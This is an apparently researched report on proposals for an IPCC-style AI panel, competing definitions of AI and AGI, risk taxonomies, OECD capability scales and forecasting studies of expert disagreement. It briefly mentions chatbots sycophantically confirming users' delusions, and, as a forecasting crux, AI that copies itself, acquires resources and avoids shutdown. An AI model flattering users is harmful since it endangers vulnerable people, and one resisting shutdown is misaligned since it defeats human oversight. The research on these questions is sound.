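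An international panel could assess all of AI or only advanced systems. A report on advanced systems alone can go deeper, and its writers have fewer subjects to argue about, but it leaves out technologies such as facial recognition and recommendation algorithms, which already affect many people. Many governments, including those of China, France and low-income countries, worry at least as much about missing the benefits of AI as about its dangers, and they may ignore a report that covers only risks. If the panel widens the scope to satisfy them, countries such as the UK and the US may object that the other subjects obscure the discussion of risk.

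None of the four designs would let the experts recommend policy. Suleyman argued that a panel avoids conflicts of interest by doing no research and proposing no policy. But experts may lose interest if nothing follows from their work, as happened at GPAI, and governments may not know what to do with findings alone. One answer is to clearly separate reports on the science of advanced AI from reports on policy responses, as the OECD's experts wanted at a meeting in November 2024 (OECD, 2024).

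Nearly all of these choices involve a trade-off between legitimacy and speed. Every additional government that nominates, comments or votes makes the report harder to dismiss but slower to finish. Producing two reports, one independent and one led by the UN, avoids the trade-off within each, but the two may contradict each other. Pouget and colleagues suggested that the UN formally request the independent report as an input to its own, without having to agree with it. As a precedent they cited the Stern Review, a 2006 British government study of the economics of climate change, which influenced the UN's work without any such request. They accepted that if only one report were possible, the UN should lead it. Governments later set up a UN panel alongside the International AI Safety Report. Pouget and colleagues had recommended an IPCC-style process, but governments had the panel report annually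 and gave themselves no control over its text.

### Is the IPCC the wrong model?

Some critics of an "IPCC for AI" object to the IPCC itself. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, made this case in *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, published in Forbes after the Bletchley summit. It accused the IPCC of exaggerating risks, pressing scientists to conform and letting governments fill author teams with allies. Spiked's *AI hysteria is out of control* (2023) warned that a panel would take the debate away from the public and hand it to technology companies and officials.

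Others think the IPCC errs in the opposite direction. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) said that governments with an interest in low estimates had pressured the IPCC, and that its reports had understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of model projections. They expected an AI panel to face similar pressure, because developers have strong reasons to play down the risks of their systems. The cautious language that Herrando-Pérez et al. found in the IPCC's physical science volume fits this criticism better than the opposite one. Critics on both sides believe that whoever controls the drafting can bias the result. Morse and colleagues would guard against this by having the experts include all credible positions, which would also show readers how uncertain the evidence is.

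The practical objections are harder to answer. Besides the problem of private evidence, Pouget and colleagues point out that AI's effects are harder to measure than those of climate change and more closely tied to national rivalries. A government that wants its own companies to outcompete foreign ones has a reason to contest unfavorable statements about them.

Supporters can reply that most of the proposals adopt the IPCC's purpose, a shared account of the evidence, without adopting its whole procedure. Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries could combine and anonymise sensitive company data before passing it on. An international panel also doesn't have to be slow. The IPCC finished its first assessment in under two years, and Velasco and colleagues note that the UN's International Resource Panel produces some reports in less than one. The proposal for intermediaries is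 the weaker part of this reply, because it depends on companies cooperating voluntarily or governments requiring them to.

Bommasani would keep the IPCC's aim of forming consensus but start with small trials at NeurIPS, run by the research community. Bommasani thinks AI researchers have had little practice at reaching consensus because so little has depended on it.

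## Common definitions, risk categories and capability scales, 2019 to 2026

People who disagree about where AI is heading often use the same words for different things. The AI Impacts surveys showed how much a question's wording can change the answers. Since 2019, the OECD, the European Union and the United Nations have each defined the term "AI system". Researchers have also sorted AI's risks into categories and built scales for its capabilities.

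### Four definitions of an AI system

The OECD adopted its first definition of AI in May 2019, as part of its AI Principles, and member countries approved a revised version in November 2023. The OECD said that governments need a definition before they can legislate, and that a shared one helps different countries' rules work together. It hurried the revision partly to align its text with laws then being prepared in the EU and Japan. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adopted most of the new wording. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) gives a looser description.

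Eryk Salvaggio (2026) compared the four texts in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. The table compares their main elements.

| | OECD 2019 | OECD 2023 | EU AI Act 2024 | UN panel 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Objectives** | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit" | Not mentioned |
| **What the system does** | Makes outputs | Infers from input how to generate outputs | Same as OECD 2023 | "perceive, learn and act"; infers from inputs |
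| **Outputs** | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Adds content | Same as OECD 2023 | Adds actions |
| **What it influences** | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | Same as OECD 2023 | Not mentioned |
| **Autonomy** | "designed to operate with varying levels" | Systems "vary in their levels" | "designed to operate with varying levels" | "varying degrees" |
| **Change after release** | Not mentioned | Systems vary in adaptiveness | System "may exhibit adaptiveness" | Varying adaptiveness |

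The OECD removed "human-defined" from its 2019 definition of an AI system because nobody writes down all the objectives of a modern one. ChatGPT, for example, acquires its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly from people's feedback on its answers. A company could have argued that such a system fell outside a strict reading of the 2019 definition.

Adding "content" clarified that the definition covers systems that generate text, images or video. The OECD does not think the word extended the scope, because it regards content as technically a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision. The OECD dropped "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" because readers might think that a single system's autonomy rises and falls over time. EU lawmakers, however, kept the phrase. They also wrote that a system "may" adapt after release, so a model that stops learning once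 training ends still counts as AI.

The UN wording fits older kinds of AI poorly. A logistics planner that follows rules written by engineers does not learn from data, but the OECD includes such "knowledge-based approaches" in AI. The UN panel said that it was speaking broadly, and its description has no legal force. In the EU, by contrast, the Act's rules on AI systems do not apply to a product that does not meet the definition.

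### Do the later definitions leave out the people who build AI?

Salvaggio thinks the changes obscure the role of developers. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to people twice, as setting the objectives and designing the system. The OECD dropped both references in 2023, the EU restored the one to design, and the UN panel removed it again along with any mention of objectives. Salvaggio also objects to the panel's statement that AI systems "learn from experience represented by data", which makes software sound like a person. Salvaggio worries that policymakers who start from this description will ask what a system can do before they ask who made it do that.

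The OECD's change is easy to defend. "Human-defined" was inaccurate for systems that acquire objectives in training, and a definition of a product need not settle who is responsible for it. The EU Act also leaves out "human-defined", yet it places detailed duties on the companies that develop AI systems and the organisations that use them. Textbooks have long defined machine learning as improvement through experience, so "experience" is an ordinary technical term in the field.

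The UN panel's wording is harder to defend, because the OECD's reasoning supports "explicit or implicit objectives" and gives no reason to omit objectives altogether. The panel's description doesn't prompt readers to ask where a system's goals came from. The rest of the report partly makes up for this. Its central findings include the concentration of AI development in a few companies and countries, and a later passage, which Salvaggio quotes with approval, attributes harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions".

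Salvaggio attributes the wording partly to panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio's concern with extreme risks. There is little evidence for this. The OECD had dropped "human-defined" three years earlier for a different reason, and the panel has 40 members with very different specialities.

### A new name in the United States

A US executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" but did not change the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). The main definition in US law, from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, copies the OECD's 2019 definition almost word for word, including the phrase "human-defined objectives".

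The order therefore brings no new systems under existing law, but it makes official documents harder to compare. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities, but a federal agency may now use nearly the same word for mail-sorting software. Anyone who counts how often governments discuss superintelligence, or asks officials when they expect it, will have to check which meaning officials intend.

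### Two ways to sort the risks

The International AI Safety Report divides risks from general-purpose AI into three groups according to how the harm comes about:

- **Malicious use:** people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example in fraud or cyberattacks.
- **Malfunctions:** a system fails or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. This group includes unreliable answers and loss of human control.
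- **Systemic risks:** harm follows from the widespread use of AI, even if each system works as expected. Job losses and weaker human autonomy belong here in the 2026 edition.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery and colleagues launched in 2024, is a database. Its first version held 777 risks that they had extracted from 43 existing classifications, and they have added more since. They sort every entry in two ways. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. Each question also has an "other" option for unclear cases. The domain taxonomy records the subject, in seven domains:

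1. discrimination and toxicity
2. privacy and security
3. misinformation
4. malicious actors and misuse
5. human-computer interaction
6. socioeconomic and environmental harms
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations

Both schemes easily classify a simple crime, such as a fraudster cloning someone's voice to trick a relative into sending money. The Safety Report classifies it as malicious use. The MIT repository lists the cause as human, intentional and post-deployment, and the domain as malicious actors and misuse.

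Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, is more difficult. The United Nations report links it to several severe mental health incidents, including deaths. A chatbot could keep confirming a user's delusion, and the user could come to harm.

| Question | Likely answer | Why someone might answer differently |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Report group | Malfunction | The harm may come from people's growing emotional dependence on chatbots, which is a systemic risk |
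| MIT: who causes it? | AI | Developers chose to train the chatbot on users' approval |
| MIT: intentional? | No | Little room for doubt if nobody wanted the harm |
| MIT: when? | After deployment | The tendency arose in training |
| MIT: domain | Human-computer interaction | Unreliable behaviour also fits AI system failures |

Anyone using the Safety Report's scheme has to decide whether the chatbot malfunctioned, which is awkward if developers trained it to please users and it did so. The MIT scheme avoids this question, because the case can go under human-computer interaction, with a separate record that nobody intended the harm. But users of the MIT scheme must also record whether a human or an AI caused the harm, and their answer will depend on whether they describe the company's training choices or the chatbot's behaviour. Salvaggio and the UN panel disagree on the same point.

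In the repository's first version, Slattery and colleagues classed 51% of risks as caused by AI and 34% as caused by humans. These figures reflect how authors describe AI risks, not how often AI systems or people cause harm. The Safety Report's three groups are easier to remember and suit a report with a chapter on each, while the MIT scheme is better for finding gaps in a large literature.

### The OECD's capability indicators

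In June 2025, after five years of work, the OECD released a beta version of its AI Capability Indicators to give governments a common way to describe what AI can do. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing specialists built the scales, and 25 other researchers reviewed them in late 2024.

The indicators cover nine human abilities, each with five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 means that AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The experts described the levels in between by what systems can do, so a level does not correspond to a particular test score. In manipulation, for instance, a level 2 robot handles objects of various shapes in a controlled setting with no time limit. A level 3 robot can work in a moderately cluttered, changing setting.

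The experts based each score on the highest level at which the best available AI performed reliably. They used benchmarks and competition results where these existed and their own judgement elsewhere, especially for social interaction and creativity. The scores below, from the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, describe AI in November 2024.

| Ability | Level | Main reason for the score |
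|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Broad knowledge and many languages, but weak analytical reasoning and invented facts |
| Social interaction | 2 | Good memory of conversations, but limited social perception |
| Problem solving | 2 | Rule-based systems excel at narrow tasks; language models are too unreliable |
| Creativity | 3 | The game-playing system AlphaZero found surprising strategies |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Systems adjust their approach, but judge their own knowledge poorly |
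| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Systems apply knowledge to new situations, but do not keep learning |
| Vision | 3 | Systems cope with modest changes in lighting and appearance |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robot arms work well in controlled factories |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots manage simple tasks in orderly surroundings |

No single system had this set of abilities. AlphaZero earned the creativity score, and language models would have received a 2. In problem solving, the OECD's *From PISA to AI* places language models at level 1, below rule-based systems, which the UN's description of AI fits poorly. If the OECD someday awards a 5 on all nine scales, it will also need to check whether a single system reached that level on all of them.

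The levels aren't equal steps either, so a gain of one level in vision may be much larger or smaller than a gain of one level in language. The experts put past achievements at the bottom of each scale and unsolved problems at the top, which is partly why every score was a 2 or a 3. Some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. The scales are also inconsistent about when AI will stop inventing facts. The knowledge scale places this at level 5, while the metacognition scale places the ability to evaluate knowledge critically at level 3. The OECD acknowledges these problems.

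Even the scoring rule has two versions. The overview requires a system to show "most aspects" of a level, whereas the methodology chapter requires all of them. The difference matters for language. The experts thought the best models were on the border between levels 2 and 3, and gave them a 3 because they met most of the level 3 description.

The OECD planned a first update for early 2026, and the EU's online platform Futurium listed keeping the indicators up to date as one of the project's two priorities for that year. But in July 2026 the OECD still called the indicators a beta version and had not published revised scores. The published scores leave out the reasoning models and AI agents released in 2025 and 2026, so they are not a reliable description of current AI.

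They are still in use. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) used them as the starting point for the OECD's scenarios in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) compares them with the abilities that different occupations require, and finds that AI is closest to meeting the requirements of routine administrative work and furthest from meeting those of jobs that need complex decisions and an understanding of people. An update could change those results, particularly for occupations that depend on problem solving.

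### Defining general intelligence by levels or test scores

The OECD suggests that level 5 on all nine scales could mark artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches the full range of human mental abilities. Others have tried to define AGI more directly.

In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", which rates systems by how well they perform and how general they are. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises the thresholds. A "Competent" general system performs as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks. "Expert" requires the 90th percentile and "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. On this scale the chatbots of 2024 were "Emerging AGI", one level below Competent, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, was a narrow Virtuoso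 system.

According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that this makes generality a yes-or-no matter, and proposed five levels based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. The phrase "most tasks" is also a problem, because the result depends on which tasks someone lists. Google DeepMind returned to the subject in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which sets out a taxonomy of human mental abilities and criticises existing tests for weak comparisons with people.

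*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts tests of human intelligence to score AI on ten abilities, including mathematics, reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Each ability contributes up to 10 percentage points, and only a total of 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. The paper's 33 authors include Bengio and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, so people can agree on a definition of AGI without agreeing on how close it is.

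*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up the scores, because strength in one ability can then hide a complete lack of another. A system with full marks in nine abilities and zero in the tenth would score 90%, even if the missing ability were learning anything new. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, avoids this but is unstable. GPT-5 would score 0% because it scores zero for memory. If it scored 10% for memory, its geometric mean would jump to 49%, while the ordinary total would rise from 57% to 58%. The choice of method affects any claim that AI is "halfway" to AGI, but not what counts as AGI, since both methods give 100% only for full marks in every ability.

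| | OECD indicators | Levels of AGI | AGI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Result** | Nine separate levels | A performance level, and narrow or general | One percentage from ten abilities |
| **Human standard** | All aspects of each ability | Percentiles of skilled adults | A well-educated adult |
| **Physical skills** | Included | Not required | Excluded |
| **AI systems rated** | Levels 2 and 3 (late 2024) | "Emerging" (about 2024) | GPT-5: 57% (2025) |

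The same number can mean different things on different scales. Level 3 is well short of human ability on the OECD's scales, but on Google DeepMind's it means outperforming about 90% of skilled adults. A system confined to a computer could reach 100% on the AGI score and still fail the OECD's standard because it cannot handle physical objects. All three ratings also describe older systems. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page for the AGI score still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

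### Which disagreements disappear

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed testing whether a dispute is about words by setting aside the disputed word and seeing whether the people involved still disagree. Many arguments about whether AGI has arrived would end if people stopped using the term. For example, two people who disagree about whether GPT-5 is AGI could easily agree on its scores in mathematics and memory. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on human intelligence tests or on how efficiently a system learns new skills did not, and an economic definition gave no clear result without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones alone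 selected and scored the definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts are less secure than the finding that they differ.

Forecasts can differ widely even when people share a definition. Everyone who answered the AI Impacts question about high-level machine intelligence in 2023 read the same definition, yet their forecasts differed by decades. Some may have understood it differently, but this probably does not explain the whole range. The OECD's common scale did not remove the disagreement either. The experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted could not rule out either a plateau near 2025 levels or AI that broadly surpasses people by 2030. Better definitions cannot resolve their uncertainty about how AI will develop.

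Other disputes are about what to measure, such as whether physical skills belong in a definition of general intelligence, or whether learning speed matters more than performance. More test results will not settle these questions. Aguilera Briones argues that such definitions contain value judgements, so people may continue to disagree even when they accept the same evidence. In practice, people can often choose a definition based on what they need it for. A labour ministry needs to know about physical skills because many jobs require them, whereas someone studying whether AI could automate AI research can mostly ignore them.

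A dispute over a word can still have serious consequences when a law or contract uses it. If a regulation applies only to AGI, whoever defines AGI decides when the regulation takes effect, and AI companies have a financial interest in the definition. Aguilera Briones therefore recommends recording who wrote a definition, who benefits from it, who checks whether a system meets it and who may change it. A government could avoid part of the problem by tying its rules to specific abilities, such as carrying out a cyberattack without human help, but people would still have to agree on how to test for them.

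## Recording and explaining expert disagreement, 2022 to 2026

Experts who accept the same definition of an event can still give very different forecasts for it, and surveys that collect only dates cannot show why. To find the reasons, researchers since 2022 have paid experts to debate one another, questioned the same people every month, and asked for separate forecasts assuming slow and rapid AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which develops and tests forecasting methods, ran most of these studies.

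### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The institute's first large study of this kind was a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions on subjects from near-term technology to human extinction. They forecast and discussed in four stages, and the rules rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

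*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion, although both groups had good reason to share their best arguments. The experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

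The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with the outcomes of the first 38 questions to resolve. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual result.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
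| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. General caution about new technology therefore doesn't explain why they were wrong about AI.

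Across all subjects, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules: assume no change, or extend the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

The participants who were most accurate on short-term questions were not consistently more or less worried about long-term risks than the others. The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term warnings deserve more trust. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

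### What pooling does to a disagreement

The tournament also showed why panels combine forecasts. The median answer was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. However, a combined forecast may not match anyone's actual view.

Suppose ten experts forecast whether AI will be able to carry out AI research from start to finish without human help by 2035. Five say 1% and five say 50%. There are several ways to combine their answers:

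- **Mean:** (5 × 1% + 5 × 50%) ÷ 10 = 25.5%.
- **Median:** the midpoint between the fifth and sixth answers, which is also 25.5%.
- **Geometric mean of odds:** a probability p corresponds to odds of p ÷ (1 − p), so 1% becomes 1/99 and 50% becomes 1. With five people on each side, the geometric mean is the square root of 1/99 × 1, or about 0.1005. Converting back gives 0.1005 ÷ 1.1005, or about 9%.

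None of the ten experts believes that the chance is 9% or 25.5%. The median and the geometric method are also sensitive to different changes in the answers. If an eleventh expert said 1%, the median would drop from 25.5% to 1%. If the five sceptics said 0.01% instead of 1%, the mean would hardly change, but the geometric method would give 1% instead of 9%.

The best way to combine forecasts depends on what the combined figure is for. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) use medians for their main results because these are likely to be more accurate. To study disagreement, they instead combine everyone's full range of expectations into one wide distribution. They accept that this distribution may be a worse forecast, since methods that aim for accuracy tend to erase the differences between people.

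### Searching for cruxes

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023 to find out why the two sides had disagreed about AI. In this kind of study, people with opposing views work together to identify what divides them. The institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" experts. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

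Sceptics and concerned participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate caused little of this fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

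Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main problem. The participants therefore looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would bring the two sides closer together. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues measured each candidate question's "value of information" (how much the answer would change one person's forecast, on average) and "value of discrimination" (how much it would change the gap between two people's forecasts).

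One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points on average, or by about 5%.

In an invented example of such a calculation, Ana is one of the five experts from the earlier example who said 50%, and Ben is one of the five who said 1%. Their possible crux is whether an AI system will reliably complete month-long research projects by the end of 2028.

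| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI completes such projects by 2028 | 60% | 20% |
| Chance of fully automated AI research by 2035, if it does | 70% | 3% |
| Chance of fully automated AI research by 2035, if it does not | 20% | 0.5% |
| Overall forecast | 50% | 1% |

Each overall forecast is a weighted average. Ana's is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%, and Ben's is 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1%.

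Only part of Ana and Ben's 49-point gap comes from their disagreement about 2028. If Ana accepted Ben's 20%, her overall forecast would fall to 30%, closing the gap by 20 points. If Ben accepted Ana's 60%, his overall forecast would rise only to 2%, closing it by one point. The average of the two is 10.5 points, so the crux explains about 21% of the gap. The other 79% comes from what Ana and Ben think would happen next.

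The answer in 2028 could even widen the gap between them. If AI does complete the projects, Ana will say 70% and Ben 3%, a gap of 67 points. If it doesn't, the gap will shrink to 19.5 points. Averaging their probabilities for the crux gives 40%, so the expected gap is 0.4 × 67 + 0.6 × 19.5 = 38.5 points, again a reduction of 10.5 points. A better crux for this pair would test whatever makes Ben doubt that success on month-long projects would lead to fully automated research.

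Rosenberg and colleagues found the same difficulty among real participants. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about whether researchers could make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and evidence of AI systems seeking power. Near-term economic effects, which people often discuss, were weak cruxes for both groups. A highly informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. The researchers think people would mostly treat such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence, although some might follow their peers regardless.

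The groups were much closer on other questions. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The sceptics saw a 30% chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, and the concerned group saw 40%. They differed mainly on timing. The median concerned participant thought AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

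The study had 22 participants, so its results can suggest causes of disagreement but cannot show how common each one is. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and people in the effective altruism movement recommended the concerned experts, so that group may not represent concerned experts in general.

### A panel that answers every month

In 2025 the institute began a three-year panel of computer scientists, economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and superforecasters, alongside a sample of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's monthly surveys and first results. The variation in the forecasts came about equally from individuals' own uncertainty and from disagreement between them.

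Researchers can ask members of the panel (LEAP for short) the same question again to see whether individuals have changed their minds. In 2025 and again in April and May 2026, members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

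In the same wave, the institute asked members to forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of that agreement before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median forecast date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

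In 2022, superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts did, but on this panel they expected slightly faster progress. Their median date for AGI was 2047. They expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Experts and superforecasters both expected the longest such horizon at the end of 2026 to be about three and a half hours. METR reported one of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

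In other waves, experts gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of AI killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. The next wave, in June and July 2026, covered benefits. In the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median forecast for US life expectancy in 2100 is 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. Experts expected global life satisfaction to barely change in either case. Someone who expects rapid progress could therefore be more worried about catastrophe and more hopeful about health than someone who expects slow progress.

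*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the scenario question made respondents choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress, with no option for "none of these". Readers also noticed that the question asked respondents to predict which scenario other panel members would choose, but the first write-up treated the answers as respondents' own probabilities. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's post *Introducing LEAP* say that the institute corrected both the post and the report.

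Short summaries can also lose detail. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment complained that a blog post summarizing a longer report overstated superforecasters' confidence that AI would soon match them at forecasting. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in how they compare with AI, but readers can check its complaint against the full report.

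### Separating AI progress from its economic effects

Two economists may disagree about future growth because they expect different AI systems or because they expect the same systems to have different effects. Karger and colleagues tried to separate these causes in a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample included 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, and 38 superforecasters. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the invited economists and AI experts completed it.

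Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take a person five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The economists' average probabilities were 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%, respectively. They also forecast growth and other outcomes, overall and within each scenario.

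Karger and colleagues then divided up the variance of the economists' forecasts, a measure of how widely they spread. If Y is economic growth and S is the scenario, then:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

The first term on the right is the average spread within each scenario. The second is the spread between the scenarios' expected results. Each term then splits into people's own uncertainty and differences between people. For US growth in the five years to 2030, the shares were:

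| | Each person's uncertainty | Disagreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| **Within scenarios** | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| **Between scenarios** | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Most of the spread came from individuals' own uncertainty. Nearly all of the disagreement between people was about how AI at a given level of ability would affect the economy. For the share of people in the labour force in 2050, disagreement within scenarios accounted for 39.7% of the spread and disagreement between scenarios for 0.2%. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that people disagreed about AI rather than economics.

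The finding depends partly on how little difference these economists expected AI to make. Their median growth forecast was 2.0% a year in the slow scenario and 3.3% in the rapid one. Because these forecasts are so close, disagreement about which scenario will happen cannot affect the overall growth forecast much. It would matter far more among the researchers who think rapid progress could raise growth to 30%.

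Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that respondents may have pictured different AI systems under the same "rapid" label, in which case some disagreement about AI would look like disagreement about economics. The survey prominently displayed past growth figures, which may have kept forecasts close to historical levels. Still, LEAP members who answered in February 2026 gave higher probabilities to rapid progress without making very different economic forecasts, which supports the original conclusion.

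### Scaling and automated AI research

In March 2025 the AAAI, the association behind the 2009 Asilomar panel, published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question gave no date and left "current AI approaches" open to interpretation, so someone who regarded training models to reason step by step as a new approach could expect AGI within a few years and still answer "very unlikely".

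For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then gradually takes over research.

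Participants disagreed about what stands in the way. Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path through steady improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles, such as the difficulty of recognising an original idea before anyone has tested it. Fifteen participants, including optimists and sceptics, distinguished between coming up with good research ideas and carrying them out, and many of them expected AI to find coming up with ideas harder.

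Field and colleagues asked what evidence would change people's minds and got answers in 22 interviews. Eight mentioned programming ability, such as producing 10,000 lines of correct code or working independently for much longer. These answers could become cruxes if researchers turned them into precise questions with dates. The sample was small and not random, and only one author developed the answer categories, so the study is better evidence of the reasons people give than of how many hold each view.

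### Why experts disagree

A single dispute can have several of these causes. The study *Why They Disagree* breaks down arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises about definitions, facts, causes and values. The forecasting studies and interviews suggest a similar mixture.

People who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether a predicted event has happened if they define it differently. In mid-2026, LEAP experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count under the panel's rules because the models were already public, but someone using a looser definition could reasonably say that the event had happened.

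Experts also see different evidence. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed said that people inside AI companies remember what systems could do two years earlier and which objections turned out to be false. Outsiders cannot see unreleased systems. But companies also attract people who already believe in rapid progress, and companies have reasons to exaggerate that progress to investors. Some academics, meanwhile, said that talking about an intelligence explosion could damage their reputation. Unequal access to evidence probably explains only part of the disagreement, since Karger and colleagues found much larger differences within groups of experts than between groups.

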